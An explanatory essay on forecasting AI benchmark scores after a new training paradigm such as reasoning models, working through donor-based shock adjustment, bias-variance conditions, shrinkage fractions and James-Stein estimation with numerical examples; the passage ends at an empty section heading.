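# Forecasting AI benchmark scores after a new training paradigm by borrowing from earlier technology jumps

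## The forecasting problem after a new training method

Forecasters of AI capability usually plot the best score that any model has reached on a benchmark (a standard test) against the date, fit a trend and extend it. This works as long as developers keep improving models in roughly the same way as before. When they adopt a new training method and scores jump off the trend, the forecaster has many scores from before the change and almost none from after it. One remedy from econometrics is to find earlier series that went through a comparable jump, measure how far each departed from its own trend, and add the average departure to the forecast.

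The question arises for AI with OpenAI's release of o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the model write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and models built this way soon became known as reasoning models. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included scores on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. With one attempt per problem, the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems, o1-preview 44.6% and o1 74.4%. (The 9.3% is from the appendix; the main text has 12%.) On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-4o scored 88.0% and o1 90.8%.

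A forecaster trying to predict that week what the best score would be in September 2025 had a trend line based entirely on models without the new training. The only evidence about models with it was one company's table of results, which showed a jump but not whether later progress would be faster, slower or at the old pace.

### Benchmark curves and their ceilings

The usual curve is a running maximum, which plots the highest score any model has reached by each date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls this the "frontier envelope." The curve can never fall, and it stays flat when a new model doesn't beat the previous best.

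Scores also can't rise above 100%, and in practice the ceiling is often lower, because errors in a benchmark's answer key limit what even a perfect model can score. Benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on each of 60 language benchmarks with the noise expected from a finite set of questions. It rated saturation high or very high on 29 of them because the leading models' scores were so close together.

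The paper also distinguishes saturation from stagnation. In both cases the top models have similar scores, but the scores are near the ceiling on a saturated benchmark and well below it on a stagnant one. A new kind of model can widen the gaps between scores on a stagnant benchmark again, and the paper mentions reasoning models as an example. The distinction matters to forecasters because a curve stuck at 10% looks as flat as one stuck at 95% but has room for a large jump.

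### Putting different tests on one scale

Ceilings make raw percentage points a poor unit for comparing jumps. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed so that they could compare students who had sat different exams, offers a better one. In its simplest form it gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of the difference:

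P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A common extension multiplies ability minus difficulty (θ − b) by a slope, which sets how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. Suppose the slope is 0.2 and a new training method adds 10 units of ability. A model that started level with the difficulty goes from 50% to 88%, a gain of 38 percentage points. A model that started 10 units above it goes from 88% to 98%, so the same gain in ability raises its score by only about 10 points.

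On the log-odds scale, where the logistic curve becomes a straight line, o1's gain over GPT-4o is about 3.3 on AIME and about 0.3 on MMLU. So the ceiling at 100% doesn't fully explain the difference. MMLU may have a shallow slope or a lower effective ceiling, or o1 may really have improved more at contest mathematics than at general knowledge, but two benchmarks aren't enough to tell which.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, jointly estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. Two models can then share a scale without having taken the same test, if enough other models link their tests. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130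 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page. Because the index gives each model a single number, it hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues point out that Claude models score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on a visual one. If a new training method helped mainly with mathematics, the index would similarly understate that gain.

The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times skilled people on the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve relating a model's chance of success to task length, and the model's horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17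 minutes therefore describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can run unattended. The scale has no upper bound in principle, but the task suite limits it in practice, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. One of the main authors of the measure, writing for METR (2026), added that many readers overstate its precision.

### Shock, risk, bias and variance

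Call the series to be forecast the target series, and a change of training method large enough to break its trend a paradigm shock. The shock effect is the gap between what the series does afterwards and what its earlier trend implied. On a trending curve the gap has two parts. A level jump is a one-off gain, and a slope change is a different rate of progress from then on. With time h since the shock measured in years,

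shock effect at h = level jump + slope change × h

A level jump of 4 points with a slope change of 6 points a year gives an effect of 5.5 points after three months and 10 after a year. Early data mostly show the jump, but a year-ahead forecast depends more on the slope change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found both a jump and a slope change in the curves for reasoning models.

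The forecast origin is the date on which the forecaster commits to a forecast, which may use only information available by then. It is easy to break this rule by accident when replaying a forecast from September 2024. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon existed then, and GPT-5, which now anchors the ECI scale, came out in August 2025. A replay on today's index therefore uses numbers estimated partly from data on later models.

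The baseline forecast extends the target's pre-shock trend and ignores the shock. The usual measure for comparing it with an alternative is forecast risk, the expected squared forecast error. Risk is the sum of the squared bias, the variance, and the target's remaining unpredictable movement. The forecaster can influence the first two. Bias is the forecast's average signed error over many imagined repetitions of the problem, and variance is how much the forecast scatters around its own average.

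Suppose shocks of a certain kind lift a score by 10 points on average after a year. Treat the old trend as known exactly. The baseline forecast then has a bias of 10 and no variance, for a risk of 100. A forecaster who borrows from earlier jumps adds 8 points on average, a little too few, and the amount varies with a standard deviation of 6 depending on which jumps happen to be on record. That gives 2² + 6² = 40, far better than 100. If the earlier jumps are so erratic that the standard deviation is 12, the sum is 4 + 144 = 148, and ignoring the shock would have been wiser. Break-even lies just below 10. (The target's own unpredictable movement adds the same amount to every one of these figures.)

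Old-regime bias can be very large in real AI data. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether an AI judge could compare models' correct solutions to easy problems and infer how those models would do on harder ones. It calibrated the method on models from late 2024 and applied it to mathematics results from early 2025. The mean squared error was 0.24 for three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, for which the predictions were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Squaring those misses gives 4.4 to 9.0, so consistent underprediction explains nearly all of the error. Inferring ability from transcripts is a different task from forecasting a date, but a trend line faces the same kind of failure after a shock.

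### Four ways to forecast from September 2024

One option is to keep the old trend, and the best argument for doing so is that a long trend already includes past paradigm changes. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists several, including the transformer architecture in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning at answer time in 2024. It argues that new paradigms have let scaling continue when old ones ran out, so the next will probably begin where the last one stops working and proceed at the same rate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds that general capabilities tend not to show large, sudden jumps. When Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability scores from the start of September 2024, a date they picked as close to the worst possible, the trend line "slightly underestimated" the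 following year's scores.

The forecast depends heavily on how far back the trend line starts, because a line fitted from 2019 has earlier changes of method built into its slope, while one fitted from early 2023 to mid-2024 has hardly any. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* also disputes whether a single line makes sense, objecting that METR's plot combines two kinds of system: base models, which seem to have topped out at tasks of a few minutes around 2023, and reasoning models, which went further by other means.

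The forecaster can instead borrow from earlier jumps. Wang and Eck (2026), in *postshock*, describe software for this, built on a method that Lin and Eck published in 2021. Each earlier series that went through a comparable shock, and whose later values are known, is a donor series, and together they form the donor pool. The donor-adjusted forecast is

baseline forecast + weighted average of the donors' estimated shock effects

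Donors provide an estimate of the shock effect before the target's own effect can be observed. The forecaster of September 2024 lacked such an estimate. The donors' average estimates the typical effect of such shocks, and it can improve the forecast without matching the target's effect, as long as it reduces squared bias by more than it increases variance. But if the baseline's slope already reflects past jumps, as the long-trend view holds, adding their average counts them twice.

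Waiting for new data and refitting removes the need for analogies. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress and found that, with moderate noise, their method detected it within two to three months. A forecaster who can postpone the decision by a quarter may therefore do better to wait than to argue about which past episodes resemble the present one. However, the same procedure raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration. Detecting a change in trend is also much easier than estimating the new slope. In April 2026, some nineteen months after o1-preview, Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves and still could not estimate the growth rate precisely. An intermediate option is intercept correction, which shifts the whole forecast by the target's most recent miss. This was possible within days of the o1 announcement, but it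 captures only the jump in level. Wang and Eck note that it can lower bias while raising variance.

Finally, forecasters can reason from how the new training method works. OpenAI's announcement showed o1's AIME accuracy rising smoothly with the logarithm of computing power, both in training and at answer time, and the company wrote that the limits on scaling this approach differed substantially from those of ordinary pretraining. A forecaster could have estimated how many more tenfold increases in computing power were affordable and converted the answer into a score, using information that an average of past jumps leaves out. But plausible mechanisms lead to very different forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) modelled capability as base ability multiplied by a reasoning component, each following an S-curve, and argued that a plateau might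 be near. Human forecasters have also had mixed results. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 88%, and the actual score was 81%. Epoch AI reports that some of those who forecast too high had reasoned that coding tasks especially suit reasoning models. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the same group forecast too low.

### The missing test

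As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested donor adjustment on AI benchmark series. Wang and Eck's applications are all financial. The two closest AI studies forecast each series from AI data alone, without borrowing a shock effect from an earlier episode. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted scores with S-curves fitted to the leading models and back-tested its forecasts on six language-model benchmarks. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves scored each curve on data not yet used to fit it.

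The case for or against borrowing therefore has to come from indirect evidence. Statistical theory can show when using an average of noisy effects lowers risk, and simulations can check this where the true effect is known, but measuring how much real technology jumps vary requires the record of past jumps in hardware and algorithms. Trials in other fields show whether people who forecast from analogous cases do better than people who don't, though usually with far more cases to draw on than AI offers. A replay of September 2024 is closest to the actual problem, but it is only one case, and luck could make a method that lowers risk on average do badly or a bad method do well.

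## When a borrowed shock effect lowers expected error

Adding a borrowed effect usually reduces a forecast's bias but increases its variance. *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information* (Lin and Eck, 2021) gives the condition under which this lowers expected error. The condition is simple enough that a forecaster with five donors can check it roughly by hand.

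### A regression with one extra term

Lin and Eck's model describes the target and the donors with the same kind of regression. The value in each period depends on a constant, the previous value, some outside variables (covariates) and random noise. In one period only, a shock adds an extra amount:

y(t) = η + φ·y(t−1) + θ·x(t) + α·D(t) + ε(t)

D(t) is 1 in the first period after the shock and 0 in every other period, so α is the shock effect. The coefficient φ sets how much of one period's value carries over to the next, θ sets how strongly the covariates x affect the series, and ε is the noise. Each series has its own coefficients.

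The method assumes that each series has its own shock effect α, drawn at random from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. In the simplest version, all series share the same distribution. In a richer version, the mean varies linearly with the covariates, so shocks that hit under similar conditions have similar expected effects.

A forecaster can borrow from earlier shocks without believing that they were drawn from a real population of shocks. The forecaster only has to assume the shocks are exchangeable, as medical researchers do when they pool trials of a treatment. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) explains exchangeability as a judgement that the effects probably differ but nobody can tell beforehand which will be larger. A forecaster who already expects the move to reasoning models to matter more than a typical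 new chip generation can't treat the two as exchangeable. Covariates that account for the expected difference can restore exchangeability for the remaining variation.

### What a donor's estimated effect contains

Each donor's post-shock outcome is known, so the forecaster can estimate the shock effect by least squares as the coefficient on D(t). Gagales, in *The Use of Dummy in Econometric Forecasting*, proves that this coefficient equals the actual value minus the value that the regression predicts when fitted to all the other observations. This is because D(t) equals 1 for only one observation, which lets the regression fit that observation perfectly and leaves it no influence on the other coefficients. If the prediction is 50 and the actual value is 58, the estimated shock effect is 8.

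The estimated effect of 8 is the difference between the observed 58 and the predicted 50, so it includes everything the regression failed to predict, including that period's ordinary noise. A longer donor record makes the prediction more precise but doesn't reduce the noise in the observed value. So however long the record is, the standard deviation of the estimation error, s, can't fall below that of the ordinary noise.

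*Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (Lundquist and Eck, 2024) adapts the method to forecast how much a price will fluctuate. It states that a donor's estimated effect converges to the true one as the series gets longer. This is hard to accept for a shock that lasts a small, fixed number of periods, because a longer series adds no observations of the shock.

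Lengthening the window after the shock is more useful. In the *postshock* software, Wang and Eck let the indicator stay at 1 for several periods and estimate one common effect over all of them, which partly averages out the noise. But if the effect grows, as it does after a slope change, the estimate blends its early and late values.

### Three averages

Lin and Eck propose three ways to combine the donors' estimates. The simplest gives every donor the same weight.

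Inverse-variance weighting weights each donor by 1/s², where s² is the variance of its estimation error. This is the best choice if all the shocks have the same true effect. If the true effects vary, even a precisely measured shock is only one draw from their distribution. *Estimation in meta‐analyses of mean difference and standardized mean difference* gives the standard weights in that case as 1/(s² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects. Suppose two donors have s² of 1 and 9, and τ² is 16. Inverse-variance weights are 90% and 10%, and the resulting average has a variance of about 14, which is worse than the 10.5 from equal weights. The random-effects weights, roughly 60% and 40%, reduce it to 10.1.

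In similarity weighting, the forecaster chooses weights for the donors that bring their weighted average covariates as close as possible to the target's. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. This calculation comes from synthetic control, a method that estimates a policy's effect on one region by comparing that region with a weighted average of others.

Suppose the target has a value of 3 on the only matching feature, and two donors have values of 2 and 6. Weights of 75% and 25% reproduce the 3 exactly. If the expected shock effect is 1 plus twice the feature, it is 5 and 13 for the donors and 7 for the target. The same weights then give the correct effect, 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 13 = 7, while the plain average gives 9. This works only because the relationship is linear and the target lies between the donors. If the target's feature were 8, the closest match would put all the weight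 on the donor at 6 and predict an effect of 13, when the target's expected effect was 17. Similarity weighting is therefore poorly suited to a shock more extreme than any on record.

With more donors than independent features, many sets of weights may fit equally well, as Lundquist and Eck point out. If we add a donor at 4 to the two above, putting half the weight on 2 and half on 4 also reproduces the 3. Both solutions are unbiased, but if the donors are equally noisy, the even split is better because it has lower variance. The variance of a weighted average grows with the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 for the even split and 0.625 for the 75/25 split.

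The date of the covariates also matters, because the original method can match on values from the first period after the shock, which the forecaster must then know or predict. Wang and Eck's software matches on values up to the shock, but it doesn't check that they were available at the forecast origin.

Averaging shock effects differs from forecast combination, which averages several complete forecasts of the same quantity, because the donors supply no forecast of the target. Evidence that combined forecasts beat single ones therefore doesn't automatically support donor adjustment.

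### Deriving the condition

Let α be the target's shock effect, with mean μ and variance τ², and let A be the donor average. Let e stand for everything else the baseline gets wrong, which is the ordinary noise of the period plus any error in the baseline's coefficients. The two forecasts then miss by

baseline error = α + e

adjusted error = α − A + e

The term e is in both. If it averages zero and is unrelated to the donors, it adds the same amount to both risks and drops out of the comparison. Without it, the expected squares are

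baseline risk = μ² + τ²

adjusted risk = τ² + Var(A) + bias²

where Var(A) is the variance of the donor average and the bias is the average of A minus μ. The variance τ² of the target's own shock is in both lines as well. The baseline can't foresee whether this particular shock will be larger or smaller than its expected size, and the donors can't either. Subtracting one line from the other leaves Lin and Eck's central result. Adjustment lowers risk when

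μ² > Var(A) + bias²

Borrowing a shock effect lowers expected error only if the square of the shock's expected size exceeds the variance of the borrowed average plus its squared bias. The adjusted forecast's expected squared error has a close counterpart in medical statistics. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* considers how well a model that ranks patients by risk will do in a new group of patients. The variance of that prediction's error is likewise the variance between groups plus the variance of the estimated average.

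For n independent donors with equal weights and the same estimation error, Var(A) = (τ² + s²)/n. The preprint of Lin and Eck's paper gives the τ² part as τ²/n², which can't be right. Averaging n independent draws divides their variance by n, and the preprint's own formula for general weights, τ² times the sum of the squared weights, gives τ²/n when every weight is 1/n. The error makes small donor pools look much better than they are. With five donors, τ = 4 and s = 2, it would put Var(A) at 1.44 instead of 4.

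### A worked example

The table is based on those five donors and the assumption that shocks of this kind raise a score by 5 points on average. It leaves out ordinary noise.

| Target's mean effect | Donors' mean effect | Baseline risk | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 + 16 = 41 | 16 + 4 + 0 = 20 |
| 5 | 11 | 25 + 16 = 41 | 16 + 4 + 36 = 56 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 + 16 = 18.25 | 16 + 4 + 0 = 20 |

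When the donors are comparable and the typical shock is large, adjustment roughly halves the risk, from 41 to 20. The target's own variation accounts for 16 of the remaining 20, and adding donors cannot reduce it. Most of the benefit comes from the first few donors. One donor would lower the risk to 36, and a hundred would lower it to 16.2.

If the donors' shocks average 11 points, the forecaster overshoots by 6 and the adjustment makes the forecast worse. Adding donors hardly helps, because the squared bias stays at 36. Weighting donors by similarity could help if the weight went to the right ones. Suppose two of the five resemble the target and come from a group with a mean effect of 5, and the forecaster gives each half the weight. Var(A) rises to 10, but the bias disappears and the risk falls from 56 to 26. If all five had been comparable, dropping three would have raised the risk from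 20 to 26.

If the mean effect is only 1.5, adjustment raises expected error even though the donors are unbiased, because the variance of their average, 4, exceeds the squared mean effect, 2.25. The break-even mean effect is 2. With nine donors, the variance would fall to 2.22, just low enough for adjustment to help. Lin and Eck observe that adjustment beats no adjustment for any nonzero mean effect once the donor pool is large enough. This holds only if the donors have the same mean effect as the target.

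### Lower risk without the right answer

Because the donor average estimates only the typical effect, adjusting can still make a single forecast worse. If the forecaster adds 5 points and the actual effect is 9, the error shrinks from 9 points to 4, but if the actual effect is 1, the error grows from 1 point to 4. Again leaving out ordinary noise, the adjusted forecast is closer whenever the actual effect is more than half the borrowed amount. In the first row of the table, with normally distributed effects, this happens about 72% of the time. In the other 28% or so, adjusting increases the error, even though it lowers the expected error.

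A forecaster also can't tell from the condition how accurate the adjusted forecast will be. Higgins and colleagues compared eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, whose results showed no detectable variation beyond chance, with 80 invented studies whose results varied enormously. They gave the invented set the same average effect and standard error as the real one. The condition uses only the average, its variance and the bias, so a forecaster with no reason to suspect bias would reach the same conclusion about both sets. But a forecast for one new case would be far less accurate in the invented set.

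Lin and Eck justify the assumption that e averages zero by the unbiasedness of least squares, but a trend line through AI scores may well be biased. Suppose, as in the double-counting objection, that past jumps steepen the trend line enough to make it run 3 points high, and that the new shock adds 5 points on average. The baseline forecast is then only 2 points too low on average, and adding 5 makes it 3 points too high. With the other numbers as in the table, the risk rises from 4 + 16 = 20 to 9 + 4 + 16 = 29.

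Measuring the donors' effects against the same kind of baseline fixes this. If the donors' old trends also ran 3 points high, their measured effects would average about 2 instead of 5, and adding 2 would be correct. Wang and Eck report a similar supplementary comparison, in which an adjustment that helped one baseline didn't necessarily help another. A forecaster therefore can't take a shock effect from someone else's analysis and add it to a different kind of trend line.

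The general pattern doesn't depend on squared error. Lundquist and Eck use a loss that depends on the ratio of the outcome to the forecast, and they find that a tiny adjustment changes almost nothing while a very large one does harm. Their algebra doesn't justify their conclusion that forecasters should avoid the plain average, because it shows only that an oversized adjustment does harm, and any of the three averages can be too large.

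### Checking the condition in advance

A forecaster has to estimate μ, Var(A) and the bias. For the variance, Lin and Eck use a bootstrap, which generates artificial data sets from the real one. After fitting each donor's regression, they draw at random from the leftover errors to build new histories, re-estimate every shock effect and recompute the average. The variance of that average over a few hundred repetitions estimates Var(A).

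One version of the procedure also redraws the donors, so some episodes appear twice and others drop out. Another keeps the donor pool fixed, so it measures only estimation error and misses the contribution of τ², because it never varies which shocks happened to be on record. In the preprint's example of an oil company's share price, the fixed-pool version gave a variance of 0.419 for the equal-weight average, while the spread of the five donor estimates, from about −0.9 to −7.1 dollars, implies a variance of about 1.2. The conclusion was the same with either variance, since the squared average was above 23.

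To estimate the bias, Lin and Eck treat the similarity-weighted average, W, as an unbiased estimate of the target's mean effect. The estimated reduction in risk from equal weights is then

W² − Var(A) − (A − W)²

This check is likely to be too optimistic, because W² exceeds μ² on average by the variance of W. When equal and similarity weights coincide, an average passes if it lies more than one standard error from zero. A normally distributed average would pass 93% of the time in the first row of the table, and 44% of the time in the last row, where adjustment does harm. Subtracting Var(A) twice would remove the optimism on average, but the check would then reject some useful adjustments.

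Bias that the covariates don't capture is a worse problem. Suppose the donors' mean is 11 and the target's is 5, but none of the matching features distinguishes them. Both A and W will then be near 11, and the check will show a gain of about 121 − 4 = 117, even though the true risk rises by 15. Lin and Eck caution that the bootstrap can't remove this kind of bias.

Their other check is leave-one-out cross-validation. The forecaster treats each donor in turn as the target, hides its post-shock value, builds an adjustment from the remaining donors, and uses the bootstrap to decide whether to apply it. The forecaster then checks that decision against the hidden value. The share of correct decisions estimates how reliable the bootstrap is for the real target.

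With five donors, this share comes from only five trials, each using four donors. Guessing by coin flip would be right in at least four of the five trials 19% of the time. Each trial also judges the decision by a single outcome, so adjusting can lose a trial even when it lowers expected error. More fundamentally, the trials only test the donors against one another. Five episodes that closely resemble each other can pass every trial and still be the wrong comparison for a sixth.

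### Where the theorem applies

Lin and Eck's propositions cover one-step-ahead forecasts of a stationary series with an additive, one-period shock and donors that are independent of the target. *Forecast adjustment under shocks* (Lundquist, 2025) extends the approach to correct other parts of a forecasting model and proves results for some special cases. Wang and Eck warn that the original guarantees don't automatically hold for every model and horizon their software supports.

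AI capability curves fall outside these limits in several ways. A stationary series drifts back toward its usual level, so a one-period shock fades. With φ = 0.5, an effect of 8 points falls to 4 in the next period, then 2, then 1. A gain in AI capability normally persists, and it grows after a slope change.

The horizon matters for the same reason. The current software computes one adjustment from the donors and adds it to the forecast at every horizon. If the effect grows from 5.5 points after three months to 10 after a year, an adjustment based on the three-month effect leaves the year-ahead forecast 4.5 points too low.

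A forecaster can avoid this by measuring how far each donor was from its old trend one year after its shock, and averaging those gaps for a one-year forecast. The comparison of risks still holds, because the subtraction doesn't depend on the regression model or on the series being stationary. But the estimation error grows with the horizon. If the donor's old slope was wrong by 3 points a year, the estimated effect is wrong by 3 points after one year and by 6 after two. A longer horizon therefore raises the break-even effect, although the effect itself also grows if the shock changed the slope.

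Additivity also fails near a benchmark's ceiling. Measuring effects in log-odds or on the ECI avoids this, but the effects still have to be comparable on the new scale.

The theory allows donors to depend on one another, but dependence makes their average noisier. If each pair of estimates in the example had a correlation of 0.5, Var(A) would be 12 instead of 4. The average of the five donors would then be noisier than the average of two independent ones, and the break-even mean effect would rise from 2 to about 3.5. So several benchmarks that jumped when the same model came out are closer to one donor than to several.

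The theorem excludes dependence between the donors and the target, but such dependence can help. A benchmark hit by the same shock as the target would provide information about that shock, and adjusting the forecast would help more if the shock's effects on the two benchmarks were positively correlated. However, that benchmark's later scores don't exist yet when the forecast is made.

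## How similar the shocks must be, and how far to shrink

For borrowing to lower expected error, the donors' shocks must also be similar enough to the target's, because the donors' squared bias adds to that error.

### Bounds on the donors' mean effect

Let μ be the target's expected effect, V the variance of the donor average, and k the ratio of the donors' mean effect to the target's. The donors then average kμ, which makes the bias (k − 1)μ. Adjustment helps when

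μ² > V + (k − 1)²μ²

Dividing by μ² and expanding the square gives

2k > k² + V/μ²

With a very large pool of independent donors, V is close to zero and the inequality holds for any k between 0 and 2. With a noisier average, k must lie between 1 − √(1 − V/μ²) and 1 + √(1 − V/μ²). In the earlier five-donor example, V was 4 and μ was 5, so V/μ² is 0.16 and k can range from about 0.08 to 1.92. The donors that averaged 11 points had a k of 2.2, just above that range. If correlation between the donors raises V to 12, the range narrows to 0.28 to 1.72. Once V exceeds μ², no value of k satisfies the inequality.

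These bounds are surprisingly wide, but adjusting helps little near their edges. When V/μ² is 0.16, adjusting with perfectly matched donors (k = 1) cuts the expected squared error by 21 points, compared with only 5 points at k = 0.2 or k = 1.8.

Donor effects can be as small as a twelfth of the new paradigm's effect and still improve the forecast slightly, but they stop helping before they reach twice its size. A forecaster choosing between two doubtful pools should therefore prefer the one with smaller effects. A pool of famous breakthroughs is likely to have effects that are too large. Large shocks probably also vary more than small ones. If the spread of donor effects grows in proportion to their mean, the upper bound in the example falls from 1.92 to 1.72.

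### The best fraction to transfer

The forecaster doesn't have to add the whole average. If c is the fraction added, the part of the risk that depends on this choice is

(1 − ck)²μ² + c²V

which is lowest at

c = k / (k² + V/μ²)

For unbiased donors, k is 1 and the best fraction is μ²/(μ² + V). The table applies the formula to the same three cases. It leaves out the 16 points of risk from the target's own variation, which c does not affect.

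| Target's mean effect | Donors' mean effect | Risk, no transfer | Risk, full transfer | Best fraction | Risk at best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 4 | 0.86 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 11 | 25 | 40 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 0.36 | 1.4 |

If the donors are unbiased, applying some fraction of their average between 0 and 1 always beats applying all or none of it. Applying 90% instead of all of it removes 19% of the variance and adds a squared bias of only 1% of μ². Applying 10% instead of none removes 19% of the squared bias and adds a variance of only 1% of V.

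In the second row, the donors that did the most harm under full transfer do the most good at the best fraction. Their shocks are 2.2 times as large as the target's, and large effects stand out better from noise. A forecaster who knew this ratio could easily scale the shocks down, so a difference in size does harm only when the forecaster doesn't know about it.

In practice the forecaster has at most a rough idea of k. Suppose k has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging the risk over that uncertainty adds the variance of k to the denominator, so the best fraction becomes 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.16), or about 0.71. With a standard deviation of 1, it falls to 0.46. Collecting more donors of the same kind reduces V but not the uncertainty about k.

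Transferring any fraction up to twice the best one beats transferring nothing. Full transfer therefore helps exactly when the best fraction is above one half, which is equivalent to the bound on k. In the example, transferring half widens the range of k for which transfer helps to between 0.04 and 3.96. If the donors are well matched, transferring half instead of all raises the risk from 4 to 7.25. If their k is 2.2, it cuts the risk from 40 to 1.25.

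### Estimating the fraction from a handful of donors

The best fraction depends on μ, which the forecaster was hoping to learn from the donors. With unbiased donors, the squared donor average exceeds μ² by V on average, so a natural estimate of the fraction is

1 − V/A²

or zero if that is negative. With V at 4 and an average of 5, this gives 0.84. But if chance pushes the average up to 7, the forecaster transfers 92% of it, and if chance pulls it down to 3, only 56%. The estimate shrinks least when the average is too high, which is when it should shrink most.

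This costs more than the best fraction could have saved. If V is known and the average is normally distributed, numerical integration gives a risk of 5.9 for a mean effect of 5, worse than the 4 from full transfer. For a mean effect of 1.5 the risk is 2.7, worse than the 2.25 from ignoring the donors. A fixed fraction of 0.7 does better than the estimated one in both cases, with risks of 4.2 and 2.2. (For much larger shocks it does worse, because the missing 30% grows with the shock.)

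V is uncertain too. With five equally noisy donors, its 95% confidence interval runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times it. If the estimated V is 4 and the average is 5, the fraction could be anywhere from zero to 0.94. With so few donors, a forecaster is probably better off choosing a moderate fraction in advance than calculating one from the data.

### James-Stein and empirical Bayes shrinkage

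Estimated shrinkage has a much better reputation than this example suggests, because of a theorem about estimating several quantities at once. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, considered n unknown means, each measured once with noise. The usual estimate of each mean is its own measurement. Stein proved that for three or more means, another method has an expected total squared error that is never higher and sometimes lower, even if the quantities are unrelated. No such method exists for one or two means.

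The reason is that noise inflates the measurements as a group. If the noise has variance 1, the sum of the squared measurements exceeds the sum of the squared means by about n, so pulling every measurement toward zero corrects for the excess. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit rule, which multiplies each measurement by

1 − (n − 2)/S

where S is the sum of the squared measurements. With ten measurements and an S of 20, each one shrinks to 60% of its size. The expected total error is 2 instead of n when all the true means are zero, and it rises toward n as they move away. The rule works equally well around any other guess chosen in advance.

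*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) derives the same rule using empirical Bayes, which estimates from the data how much the true means vary. If the means vary around a common centre with variance T², the best estimate moves each measurement a fraction 1/(1 + T²) of the way toward the centre. T² is unknown, but (n − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of that fraction.

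They tried the method on 18 baseball players, predicting each player's batting average for the rest of the 1970 season from his first 45 at-bats. The estimated fraction was 0.79, so the method moved every player's estimate most of the way toward the group average. This reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players.

Shrinking reduces error less when there are fewer series. Efron and Morris give a formula for the average error per series when the means do share a distribution. If the true shrinkage fraction is 0.79, the error is 21% of the raw measurement's when the fraction is known, about 30% when it is estimated from 18 series, and about 53% when it is estimated from only five.

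A more basic limitation for donor adjustment is that the theorem covers total error, while a forecaster with one target cares only about the error for that target. Stein remarked that if only one mean is of interest, the others "cannot make our task any easier." The method can even concentrate its error in a single unusual series. Efron and Morris put the worst-case risk for one baseball player at 4.6 times that of the raw average. Roberto Clemente hit .400 over his first 45 at-bats and .346 afterwards. The method predicted .290, slightly further off than the raw average, even though other seasons had already shown that he was exceptional.

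Efron and Morris also tested a compromise that limits how far any estimate can move from its own measurement. One version lowered the worst-case risk to about 1.5 while keeping 80% of the expected savings, and it predicted .351 for Clemente. A forecaster who has good reason to think the target's shock is exceptional could similarly limit how far the donors move the forecast.

The donors can still help with a single target, but only if we assume that its effect and theirs come from the same distribution. Stein's theorem doesn't need that assumption, but can't replace it here. Under the assumption, empirical Bayes pulls the estimate for a noisy series further toward the centre of the distribution than the estimate for a precise one. A target with no post-shock data is infinitely noisy, so its estimate is the centre itself, which makes donor adjustment the limiting case of empirical Bayes.

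The same reasoning applies to the donors' own estimates. Efron and Morris also estimated how common toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, was in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate, 0.293, had a standard deviation of 0.304, and the method cut its estimate to 0.035. The next city's rate, 0.214 with a standard deviation of 0.039, fell only to 0.192, so it then ranked above the first. A large jump in a short, erratic donor series should likewise be shrunk heavily. Shrinking the donors matters mostly for similarity weighting, which can put nearly all the weight on one or two of them. When all the donors are equally noisy, pulling them toward their common mean leaves the plain average unchanged.

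### Updating when the target's own scores arrive

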